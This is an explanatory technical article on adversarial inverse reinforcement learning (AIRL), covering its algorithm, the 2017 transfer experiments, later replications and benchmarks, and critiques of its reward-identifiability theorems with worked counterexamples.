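# Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL): how Justin Fu's method was tested, criticised and used in work on AI alignment

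## What is AIRL, and what did its authors claim for it?

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) is a machine-learning algorithm that takes recordings of an expert doing a task and infers a reward function, a numerical score that the expert's behaviour appears to maximise. Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, all at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and presented it in 2018 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Levine later chaired Fu's doctoral committee.

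Fu and his colleagues mainly claimed that if AIRL learns a reward in one environment and the environment then changes, a new agent trained on that reward should still pursue what the expert was pursuing. They argued that earlier methods of the same kind tend to learn rewards that stop working after such a change.

### Rewards, policies and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to increase its total reward. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, moves to a next state and receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The environment's dynamics are the probabilities of reaching each next state after taking a given action in a given state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

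All this assumes that somebody can write down the reward. In chess that is easy, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It is much less clear what number to give a robot for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes these examples from earlier work by Paul Christiano and colleagues. A carelessly chosen reward can also produce behaviour that nobody intended.

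Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, starts with behaviour and infers the reward behind it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

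Imitation learning copies what the expert does in each state without recovering the reward. The argument for recovering the reward is that a copied policy captures only how the expert acted in the old environment, whereas a reward lets an agent work out how to act in a new one. On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine give the example of moving from a laboratory to a home. They complain that researchers usually evaluate a learned reward in the environment where they learned it, which they compare to "testing on your training set".

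AIRL also needs an assumption about how experts behave. It treats the expert as maximising reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random (the technical term is entropy-regularised). Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, writes the policy that results as

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′)

where Q(s,a) is the expected value of taking action a in state s and behaving well afterwards, and the sum runs over all the actions available in s. Better actions are more probable, but worse ones still happen. The logarithm of π(a|s) is the soft advantage of the action: how far its value exceeds the overall value of the state. Economists who study sequences of choices arrived at the same formula separately, by supposing that each option carries a random shock to its appeal.

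### Why demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous

Suppose the demonstrations were so plentiful that an observer knew the expert's policy exactly. Many different rewards would still fit it. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that one can take any reward r, pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and form

r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without altering the optimal policy. Here s′ is the next state, and the operation is called potential shaping. It is harmless because the additions cancel along any path. What the agent gains on entering a state it gives back, suitably discounted, on leaving. Over a whole path only the potential of the starting state is left, and that is the same whatever the agent does. Ng and colleagues also proved that, for someone who does not know the dynamics in advance, no other kind of change is guaranteed to be safe.

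The problem arises when the dynamics change. Fu and colleagues show this with a world of three states, S, A and B. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, both for a reward of 0. The only move from either A or B is back to S, for a reward of +1 from A and −1 from B. There is no discounting. The best policy is to choose a, return to S and repeat, collecting +1 each time.

Now apply shaping with Φ(S) = 0, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −1:

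| State and action | Ground-truth reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| S, take a | 0 | +1 |
| S, take b | 0 | −1 |
| A, return to S | +1 | 0 |
| B, return to S | −1 | 0 |

The shaped reward comes on the outward step instead of the return. A lap through A is still worth +1 and a lap through B still −1, so the optimal policy is unchanged, and no number of demonstrations in this environment would distinguish the two columns.

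If the two actions then swap effects, so that a leads to B and b leads to A, the agent should switch to b under the ground-truth reward. But the shaped reward still gives +1 for action a, so the agent keeps choosing it, goes to B, and loses a point of ground-truth reward on every lap.

The table fails after the swap because it attaches the shaping to the action. While a led to A, rewarding a worked as a substitute for rewarding a move to A, but after the swap a leads to B. A reward that depends only on the current state could not have this problem, because it does not record which action used to lead where. The ground-truth reward in the example can be written that way, as +1 for being in A, −1 for B and 0 for S.

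Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the ground-truth reward under every set of dynamics considered. To address reward shaping, they learn a state-only reward, which does not depend on the action or the next state.

### How the algorithm works

The "adversarial" in AIRL comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one model generates samples and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. Chelsea Finn and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 that IRL could take this form, with the policy as the generator and the expert's demonstrations as the real data. In their proposal, which Fu and colleagues call GAN-GCL, the discriminator classifies whole trajectories, meaning complete sequences of states and actions. When Fu and colleagues implemented GAN-GCL, it learned very poorly because estimates based on whole trajectories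 vary so much from sample to sample, and AIRL therefore works on single steps.

Its discriminator has a prescribed form:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. The score f is learned. The other ingredient, π(a|s), is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, and the program simply looks it up and fills it in. Training then goes round a loop:

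1. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
2. Train the discriminator, by ordinary logistic regression, to separate the expert's steps from the policy's.
3. Compute a reward for each step, log D − log(1 − D).
4. Improve the policy on that reward with any standard reinforcement learning method, and start again.

The reward in step 3 looks arbitrary until one substitutes the formula for D. The denominators cancel and leave

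log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a,s′) − log π(a|s)

So the policy in effect maximises f plus a bonus for actions it rarely takes, which matches the preference for random actions that the method assumes in the expert. If exp f is 0.4 for some step and the policy takes the action with probability 0.1, then D is 0.8 and the reward is log 4, about 1.4, so the update makes the action more common. If its probability rises to 0.4, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to zero.

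When the policy matches the expert everywhere, D equals one half everywhere, so exp f must equal the expert's action probabilities. This makes f the soft advantage, which is good enough for imitation. As a reward, however, f is heavily entangled with the training environment, because it scores each action by how the expert would have rated it there. An agent that optimises f in a new environment will tend to repeat what the expert did in the old one.

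For this reason AIRL splits the score in two:

f(s,a,s′) = g + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second and third terms have the same form as potential-based shaping. The intention is for h to absorb the shaping and g to recover the reward, which can then be extracted and used elsewhere. But if g may depend on the action, it can absorb the whole advantage by itself. Fu and colleagues therefore restrict g to the current state when the aim is transfer. Within a given state, g(s) and h(s) are then the same for every action, so actions can differ in score only through h(s′), the value assigned to the next state. Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the environment and the reward, the state-only g equals the ground-truth reward up to an added constant.

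A practical drawback of the restriction is that training requires the actual next state. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), a later extension of the method, keeps the version in which g depends on state and action, on the grounds that next states are unavailable in many problems with fixed data or partial observation.

The method most similar to AIRL is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016. Both train a policy against a discriminator in much the same way, but GAIL's discriminator is an unstructured classifier. At the end of successful training, it outputs 0.5 for every state and action, which is useless as a reward, so only the policy remains. AIRL's discriminator also ends at 0.5, but its formula includes the policy's probabilities, so a constant output still determines f.

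Fu and colleagues also report that, in practice, a reward trained against a constantly changing policy can lose the signal it gave to earlier versions of that policy, which makes it hard for a new agent to learn from scratch. They reduced the problem somewhat by keeping the policy's samples from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data. *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) still uses the same basic four-step loop.

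### What the 2017 experiments found

All the expert demonstrations in the paper came from trained policies, not humans. Fu and colleagues wrote down a ground-truth reward, trained a policy on it, recorded that policy's behaviour and then hid the reward from AIRL. This makes it possible to check AIRL's answer against the true reward. It also means that the demonstrators were competent optimisers of a known reward.

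The smallest test used randomly generated problems with 16 states and 4 actions, in which the agent earned a reward of 1.0 for any action taken in one particular state. AIRL recovered this reward when the learned reward depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when it depended on both state and action. Fu and colleagues then drew new random dynamics and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy from the state-only reward performed optimally, while the policy from the state-action reward did only marginally better than acting at random.

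Two harder tests used simulated physics. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During training, a wall forces it to go round on the left; for the test, Fu and colleagues moved the wall so that it had to go round on the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and for the test they shrank and disabled its two front legs so that the old gait no longer worked. In both cases they learned a reward in the original environment and used it to train a new policy in the changed one. GAIL has no reward to retrain on, so they tested its original policy in the changed environment. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

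| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy transferred | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the ground-truth reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The maze result is very clear. State-only AIRL scored within half a point of an agent trained on the real reward, while the state-action version produced agents that headed for the old path and hit the wall.

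The ant result is more mixed. With the state-only reward, the ant turned around and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appears nowhere in the demonstrations, while every other method failed to move it forward. This is evidence that the reward captured something more general than the expert's movements. But the ant's score of 130.3 is about two fifths of the 315.5 achieved with the ground-truth reward, which does not fit well with the paper's claim that its transferred rewards give "optimal or near-optimal behavior".

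The relevant test of the theory is the comparison between the two versions of AIRL, which differ only in what g may depend on. GAN-GCL struggled to learn a reward even in the original tasks, so its failure to transfer is weak evidence about transfer.

Fu and colleagues then tested whether AIRL could imitate as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same. Each method received 50 demonstrations on four standard control tasks. The main version of AIRL used the unrestricted state-action reward, since the reward did not have to transfer to a new environment.

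| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-action reward | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

AIRL and GAIL perform about equally well, each ahead on some tasks, and both come close to the expert on most. This mattered because many researchers at the time considered IRL an indirect and inefficient way to imitate. Fu and colleagues could answer that also recovering a reward did not reduce performance.

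That answer holds for the state-action version, but the transfer results come from the state-only version. The choice of version makes little difference on three of the four tasks. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state-only version scored 891.9, against 1839.8 for the state-action version, in the same environment where the expert gave its demonstrations. Fu and colleagues do not discuss the gap. A reward that depends only on the state cannot include a cost for particular actions, which may partly explain it. No single version of AIRL both matched GAIL on Half-Cheetah and produced the kind of reward that Fu and colleagues recommend for transfer, and they did not run a transfer test on that task.

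## Could other researchers reproduce AIRL's results?

Other researchers have reproduced AIRL's results in part. Several groups have used it to match an expert on simulated control tasks, but it has done little better than random when other groups used it or when it was applied to other tasks. Fewer researchers have retested the claim that the learned reward still works when the environment changes. Their results mostly support Fu and colleagues, although one group found that success depends heavily on which reinforcement learning method is used for training.

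### The imitation library's benchmark

Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) describe *imitation*, a software library with seven algorithms for learning rewards or policies. They built it largely to give researchers reliable versions of existing methods to compare new ones against, since a new method can look better than it is if the existing one is badly coded. Its versions of AIRL and GAIL share most of their training code and differ only in the discriminator, so unrelated programming choices are less likely to explain a difference in their results.

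Gleave and colleagues trained each method five times, from different random seeds, on five simulated robots. The table gives mean scores. For comparison, it includes behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | −110 | 3444 | 2675 | 276 | 722 |
| GAIL | 2126 | 3010 | 2671 | 294 | 2643 |
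| Behavioural cloning | 1953 | 3446 | 2243 | 283 | 2512 |
| Expert | 2408 | 3465 | 2631 | 298 | 2673 |
| Random policy | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |

AIRL matched the expert on Half-Cheetah and Hopper and came close on Swimmer. It closed only about 28 per cent of the gap between random and expert performance on Walker, and about 9 per cent on Ant. Gleave and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues never tested Walker, so AIRL may perform poorly there. That doesn't explain the result on Ant, where the original paper reported good performance. Gleave and colleagues attribute this difference to Fu and colleagues' use of a custom version of the Ant environment.

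That may be right, but the cause is still uncertain. GAIL scored 2126 on the same Ant with the shared code, so the task is learnable and the common code works. Gleave and colleagues do not report running their AIRL on the custom Ant, which would have shown whether the problem was in the environment or the implementation. Their own Ant also differed slightly from the standard one because they added the robot's position to its observations and stopped episodes from ending early.

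The benchmark also covers only imitation in the original environment. According to the imitation library's documentation page, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, AIRL recovers a reward that generalises better than GAIL's to changed dynamics. The benchmark doesn't test this claim, but the library makes it easy to test by providing the learned reward with the shaping removed.

### Why results vary so much

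One cause is that the discriminator overfits. With too few examples, it can memorise the particular demonstrations instead of learning what expert behaviour looks like in general. Its scores are then of little use for improving the policy.

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, tested the discriminator on new recordings from the same expert. It should have misclassified about half of them, but it misclassified far more when trained on small sets. Larger training sets reduced the error sharply.

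Tucker and colleagues had run into the problem while trying to apply AIRL to video games, where a state consists of 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid, one of the harder robotics tasks. With only the changes needed to handle images and discrete actions, AIRL never did better than random on Atari games. They then trained the discriminator on policy samples from several recent rounds and kept the average and spread of the reward constant. In some runs they also compressed the images before passing them to the reward network.

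On Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks, the best versions performed about as well as the expert, and the extra policy samples helped most. On Enduro, an Atari racing game, the unmodified method scored zero, the same as a random policy. The improved versions scored some points, compared with more than 400 for the expert. Their policies learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars. Overfitting was evidently not the whole problem, because compressing the images reduced it more than adding data did, but adding data improved the score more.

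Fu and colleagues report keeping policy samples from the previous 20 rounds, but Tucker and colleagues describe the original implementation as using only the latest batch. By default, the imitation library also uses only the latest batch. Two programs called AIRL can therefore differ on the choice that mattered most in Catcher.

Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues pointed out in a paper presented in 2019 that episode length can also make results misleading. In many simulated tasks the episode stops when the robot falls over, and many programs assign zero reward to everything after that. A learned reward that is always positive therefore encourages the policy to prolong the episode, while one that is always negative encourages it to end the episode quickly. Either bias may happen to suit the task, and the method then scores well without having learned much from the demonstrations.

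*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes two designed to expose this bias. In both, the agent can keep moving between two states or leave early. Each step is worth +1 in one task and −1 in the other. The imitation library's GAIL matched the expert when steps were worth +1 but did worse than random when they were worth −1. The GAIL in Fu's published code had the opposite results.

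Those results are for GAIL. AIRL's reward can be positive or negative, so its formula has no built-in bias towards long or short episodes. For this reason, *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (Arulkumaran and Lillrank, 2021) also used AIRL's reward for GAIL.

Varying episode lengths can reveal information about the true reward, because the rule for ending an episode often reflects what the designer wanted. The imitation library therefore stops with an error by default if it finds episodes of different lengths. For their benchmark, Gleave and colleagues used fixed-length environments from a companion package, seals. AIRL's two failures were on Ant and Walker, where the researchers had to switch off early endings. They also switched them off for Hopper, where AIRL matched the expert, so the two failures don't show that AIRL had depended on early endings.

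Small coding choices also matter. Freire and colleagues compared Fu's original AIRL code with the imitation library's version over 15 seeds. In one task, the agent moves sideways at a constant speed and has to adjust its height to trace a parabola. The library's version came close to the expert, while the original code did worse than random. In another task, the agent walks to a randomly placed goal on a large grid, and the original code did better. The library's version, with a state-action reward, did better on most tasks. They did no tuning, so some of these gaps may come from default settings that suited one program better.

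Arulkumaran and Lillrank tuned the settings of each algorithm with the same budget of 20 trials, then trained each algorithm with five random seeds on four simulated robots. The demonstrations came from a partly trained agent.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1006 | 220 |
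| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1193 | 645 |
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1078 | 1107 |
| Training on the ground-truth reward | 936 | 1299 | 1114 | 536 |

AIRL fell well short of the demonstrations on all four tasks. On Walker2D, its learned reward can't be the only cause, because even an agent trained on the ground-truth reward reached only about half the demonstrators' score. AIRL did better than GAIL on three tasks, though the gap on Walker2D is small compared with the variation between seeds. The best of the newer methods was generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), which compares the policy's behaviour with the expert's using a fixed measure of similarity and so has no discriminator to train. Arulkumaran and Lillrank advise trying non-adversarial methods first.

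Manu Orsini and colleagues published a larger study of such choices, also in 2021. Arulkumaran and Lillrank cite it for the finding that human demonstrations can differ so much from those of a trained policy that a different form of learned reward works better. This is a limitation of the AIRL experiments above, which all used artificial experts.

### State-only rewards and the transfer tests

Other researchers have had particular trouble getting AIRL to imitate when its reward depends only on the state, which is the version Fu and colleagues recommend for transfer. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) compared their own method, EAIRL, with both this version and the one whose reward also depends on actions. EAIRL lets the reward depend on actions too. It also favours states from which the agent has more influence over what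 happens next, which discourages the policy from copying the demonstrations too narrowly. The scores are means over five trials, and each method had 20 demonstrations for the imitation tasks.

| Task | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | EAIRL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation: Half-Cheetah | 121.1 | 1826.3 | 1870.1 | 2139.8 |
| Imitation: Ant | 271.3 | 645.9 | 641.1 | 935.1 |
| Imitation: Swimmer | 33.2 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
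| Imitation: Pendulum | −134.8 | −118.1 | −116.3 | −100.1 |
| Transfer: maze with moved wall | −8.1 | −19.3 | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| Transfer: Ant with disabled legs | 175.5 | 46.1 | 348.4 | 432.7 |

The state-only version was worse at all four imitation tasks and better at both transfer tasks. On Half-Cheetah the gap was much wider than Fu and colleagues had found, but the transfer results were close to theirs. The disabled ant reached 41 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward, almost exactly the proportion in the original paper.

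Qureshi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to restricting the reward to states, which leaves out the ground-truth reward's penalty for using large forces. The ant therefore moved too aggressively and sometimes flipped over. Their own method reached 81 per cent with a reward that depends on actions, so transfer does not require a state-only reward, at least on this test. However, they were comparing their own method with baselines they had run themselves.

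One of Freire and colleagues' tasks shows how action-dependent rewards go wrong. The agent descends a small tree by choosing between two actions, 0 and 1. The expert starts at the top and always takes action 1, while the learner starts on a branch the expert never visits, where the best choice is action 0. Methods with state-action rewards did worse than random because they had learned to reward action 1 itself. State-only AIRL was closer to random because it had no information about the unvisited branch but had not learned to favour action 1.

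Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, had much less success with state-only AIRL. They rebuilt it around soft actor-critic (SAC), a newer reinforcement learning method than the one Fu and colleagues used, and supplied 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations. AIRL reached 19 per cent of the expert's score on Half-Cheetah and at most 1 per cent on Hopper, Walker and Ant, "even after tremendous tuning". An older IRL method, also with SAC and a state-only reward, reached 54 to 98 per cent on the same tasks, so neither SAC nor the state-only restriction alone can explain AIRL's failure.

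Ni and colleagues also include AIRL in a transfer comparison on the disabled ant, but they probably did not rerun it. Their scores for AIRL and for training on the ground-truth reward are identical to those in the original paper, and their GAIL score is the one Fu and colleagues reported for the maze.

### Zhang and colleagues' defence

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) respond to three kinds of criticism of AIRL: that it imitates poorly, for which they cite Tucker, Ni, Orsini and others; that its rewards transfer poorly even when SAC is used for training; and that Fu and colleagues' proof is unsatisfactory.

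To address the complaint about imitation, Zhang and colleagues used SAC and trained the policy several times between discriminator updates, which reduces overfitting. On Swimmer, Hopper, Walker and Half-Cheetah, this came close to the expert's performance and learned faster than AIRL with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another standard method. They did not include Ant in this comparison. The result is hard to reconcile with that of Ni and colleagues, who also used SAC. One obvious difference is that Zhang and colleagues had a million recorded expert steps, while Ni and colleagues had at most 16 demonstrations.

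For transfer they recommend something different. PPO is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns only from what the current policy has just done. SAC is off-policy: it stores old experience and reuses it, which makes it more economical, and it also rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. Zhang and colleagues tried each method for learning the reward in the original environment and each for training a new agent on it in the changed one. They ran the four combinations on five transfer tests with five seeds:

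- from the original maze to one with the wall moved, as in Fu and colleagues' experiment;
- from the original maze to a more complicated one;
- from a maze of intermediate difficulty to the same complicated one;
- from the normal ant to one with disabled legs, again as in the original experiment;
- from the normal ant to one with legs twice as long.

Learning the reward with PPO and reusing it with SAC worked well on all five, performing nearly as well as an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. Using PPO for both stages also did well on the simple maze. Both combinations that learned the reward with SAC did badly. Rewards saved at several randomly chosen points late in training also transferred well, so the successes did not depend on a lucky stopping point.

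If this is right, it weakens some of the earlier criticism. Zhang and colleagues name three papers from 2020 to 2022 in which AIRL with SAC served as a baseline and transferred poorly. Fu and colleagues had used trust region policy optimisation, an on-policy method similar to PPO, so the variant tested in those papers may have lost the original's ability to transfer.

It is less clear why SAC should do this. Zhang and colleagues first attributed it to SAC's bonus for random actions. In their derivation, the reward learned with SAC contains an extra term, the average log-probability of the expert's next action, which depends on the original environment. But the term appears because they assume that the expert maximises reward alone while the learner maximises reward plus randomness. If the expert also maximises reward plus randomness, as AIRL assumes, the term appears on both sides of the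 equation and cancels.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou gave a different reason in an October 2024 follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An off-policy method learns from actions that older policies chose, so it has to correct for the difference between those policies and the current one. They argue that this correction makes training noisier and that AIRL's reward learning is sensitive to the noise.

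An off-policy method with no bonus for randomness could help to distinguish between the two explanations. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had tried one, TD3, in their earlier paper. TD3's results varied so widely between random seeds, even for imitation in the original maze, that they supported no conclusion about transfer.

It is also unclear which reward Zhang and colleagues transferred. Fu and colleagues' theory concerns g alone. In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues print, the new agent trains on the whole reward that AIRL gives its policy, which also contains the shaping terms and −log π(a|s). The shaping terms do no harm, but −log π(a|s) depends on the policy learned in the old environment. If their experiments followed that procedure, the good results show that the whole reward is useful after the environment changes, but not whether g alone matches the ground-truth reward.

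## When does AIRL recover the true reward?

Fu and colleagues proved that AIRL's reward term g equals the ground-truth reward, up to an added constant, when four conditions hold: the ground-truth reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, the states are linked to one another in a way explained below, and training reaches its exact optimum. They also stated a broader theorem that allows actions to have random outcomes, but a three-state counterexample shows that this theorem is false.

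### What Fu and colleagues proved

Their paper has three theorems about recovery, all for a ground-truth reward that is state-only:

- Theorem 5.1 concerns IRL in general. Suppose a method finds a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy in the training environment, and the environment satisfies the decomposability condition. Then the learned reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics, so it gives the right policy in any environment.
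- Theorem 5.2 is a converse. A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.
- Theorem C.1 concerns AIRL itself. If the dynamics are deterministic and decomposable, and training finds the optimal score f, then g is the ground-truth reward plus a constant. The shaping term h is the value of each state to the expert, again plus a constant.

The decomposability condition requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The condition is meant to separate the part of f that depends on the current state from the part that depends on the next one. If a state can lead to x or to y, both steps start from the same current state, so any difference in f must come from the next state.

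Theorem 5.2 goes slightly too far in claiming that a disentangled reward must depend only on the current state. Potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics, as long as the shaping term uses the state the agent actually reaches. A reward shaped this way is therefore disentangled, even though it also depends on the next state. A disentangled reward still can't depend on the action. In an environment where all actions lead to the same state, an action-dependent reward would give the agent a reason to prefer some of them, while a state-only reward would not.

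### From the expert's policy to a reward

Even with ideal training, AIRL only partly identifies the reward, because it determines only that f equals the soft advantage, log π(a|s). Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that this gives no more information than the expert's choice probabilities. The economists Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to get the same information directly from observed choices. This information shows that the expert prefers one action to another, but not how much of that preference comes from immediate reward and how much from what comes later.

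Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much is missing. Pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is then exactly one reward for which the expert's policy is optimal and v gives the value of each state:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states. In an environment with 16 states and 4 actions, like the random ones Fu and colleagues used, a reward has 64 entries. The policy has only 48 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 16 unknowns, one for each state, no matter how many demonstrations there are.

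AIRL fills the gap by assuming that the reward is state-only. With deterministic dynamics, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value of a state to the expert. At the optimum this must equal g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) for every possible step. Writing Δ for the error h − V and rearranging gives

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′)

The left side does not depend on which action the expert takes from s, so Δ must be the same in every state that s can lead to. The links extend this to all states, so Δ is a constant c, and g equals r plus (1 − γ)c.

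### What goes wrong without each condition

Kang shows that the argument needs all four conditions. If g can depend on the action, then for any h, setting g(s,a) = log π(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s) makes f exactly right, so g is almost arbitrary.

Making g depend only on the state removes this freedom, but the true reward must then also depend only on the state, which rules out penalties for large forces, such as the one in the ant task. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain a policy only if a single set of state values accounts for the relative probabilities of all actions in all states. In the 16-state case, this condition gives 48 equations in 16 unknowns, so most conceivable policies have no state-only explanation.

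If the states are not all linked, Δ can take a different constant value in each linked group. In Fu and colleagues' example of laps from S through A or B, A and B are linked through S, but S is not linked to either. A state-only reward of 1 for S, 0 for A and −2 for B therefore gives the same total on every lap as the ground-truth values of 0, +1 and −1. If the environment later allowed the agent to stay in S, an agent maximising this reward would stay there for ever and collect no ground-truth reward. Fu and colleagues note that all states are linked if, during training, the agent can stay put in any state and can get from every state to every other.

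The learned function f matches the expert's soft advantage only at an exact optimum. Otherwise, it depends on the current policy and discriminator. Fu and colleagues left approximate versions of disentanglement to future work, so their theorems do not bound the error in g when the policy only nearly matches the expert. This gap is serious in practice because AIRL often performs much worse than the expert.

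### Random outcomes

When outcomes are random, f depends on which state the agent reaches, but log π(a|s) does not. If an action can lead to two states with different values of h, f can't equal the soft advantage in both cases. Kang discusses a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and colleagues that replaces h(s′) with its expected value under a learned model of the dynamics. With this change, f can equal the soft advantage, apart from errors in the model, but the reward may still be ambiguous.

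Theorem 5.1 does not account for that ambiguity. Its proof correctly shows that the learned reward can differ from the ground truth only by γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ is some potential and E[Φ(s′)] is its expected value in the next state. This difference must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues conclude that all the states reachable from s must have the same potential, which is true when outcomes are certain, but when they are random, only the expected potential has to be the same for every action.

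A made-up environment with three states illustrates the difference. From every state, action a leads to state 2, while action b leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.9.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative reward | −0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Potential that turns one into the other | 0 | −1 | −2 |

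Under the ground-truth reward, action b leads to an average reward of 0.25 and action a leads to 0. Under the alternative, both figures are 0.1 higher, at 0.35 and 0.1, because the potential averages −1 whichever action the agent takes. Both rewards therefore favour b by 0.25, or 0.225 after discounting. Later rewards don't affect the choice because the options are the same from every state. An expert of the kind AIRL assumes chooses b about 56 per cent of the time under either reward, so no amount of data would be enough to distinguish the two.

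Now suppose a leads to state 1 instead and b to state 3. The ground-truth reward favours a by 0.5 and the alternative favours b by 1.5. In the original environment, every state can lead to all three states in one step, so all the states are linked and the decomposability condition holds. According to Theorem 5.1, the alternative reward should work under all dynamics, but here it leads to the wrong action.

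AIRL would converge to neither reward. At the exact optimum of training, the discriminator outputs one half after every step. This requires h to be the same for states 1 and 3, since b can lead to either. The reward g must then be 0.25 in states 1 and 3 and 0 in state 2, up to a constant. That reward also reproduces the expert's policy perfectly, but it is wrong, and in the changed environment it makes the agent indifferent between a and b.

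Cao and colleagues give the condition that Theorem 5.1 needed. If some state-only reward explains the expert's policy, that reward is identifiable exactly when every non-constant function of the state has an expected next value that depends on the action in at least one state. The potential in the table violates this condition. Cao and colleagues also say that Fu and colleagues did not specify the role of the choice of actions precisely, and that the condition Fu and colleagues gave is insufficient on some readings.

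They also show that linking is both necessary and sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. The example has two actions and three possible next states. A third action that always led to state 1 would force the potential to be the same in every state, and the demonstrations would then determine the reward. AIRL might still fail to find it, because f depends on the state actually reached.

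### The rank condition

Zhang and colleagues consider decomposability too restrictive and hard to check, and propose a different test. It uses the matrix P of probabilities that the expert moves from one state to another, averaged over the actions the expert takes. They say the reward transfers if and only if P − I has rank |S| − 1, where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states.

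P − I can have the required rank, |S| − 1, even when the reward is not identifiable, as in the three-state example, where the rank is 2. An environment with only one action is a simpler case. The expert has no choices to make, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward, but P − I can easily have the required rank. By a standard result on Markov chains, the rank is |S| − 1 whenever the expert's movements can end up in only one closed group of states, so the rank depends on where the expert goes and doesn't show whether its choices reveal the reward.

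Zhang and colleagues' proof fails when it averages over actions, because this discards the comparisons between actions, which are the only evidence about the reward. Averaging leaves the equation (γP − I)Φ = b, where b is the unknown error in the learned reward. They solve it with b set to zero, which assumes the result they want to prove. Their condition that γP − I has rank |S| − 1 can also hold only in the limit as γ approaches 1, because for any γ below 1 the matrix is invertible and so has rank |S|.

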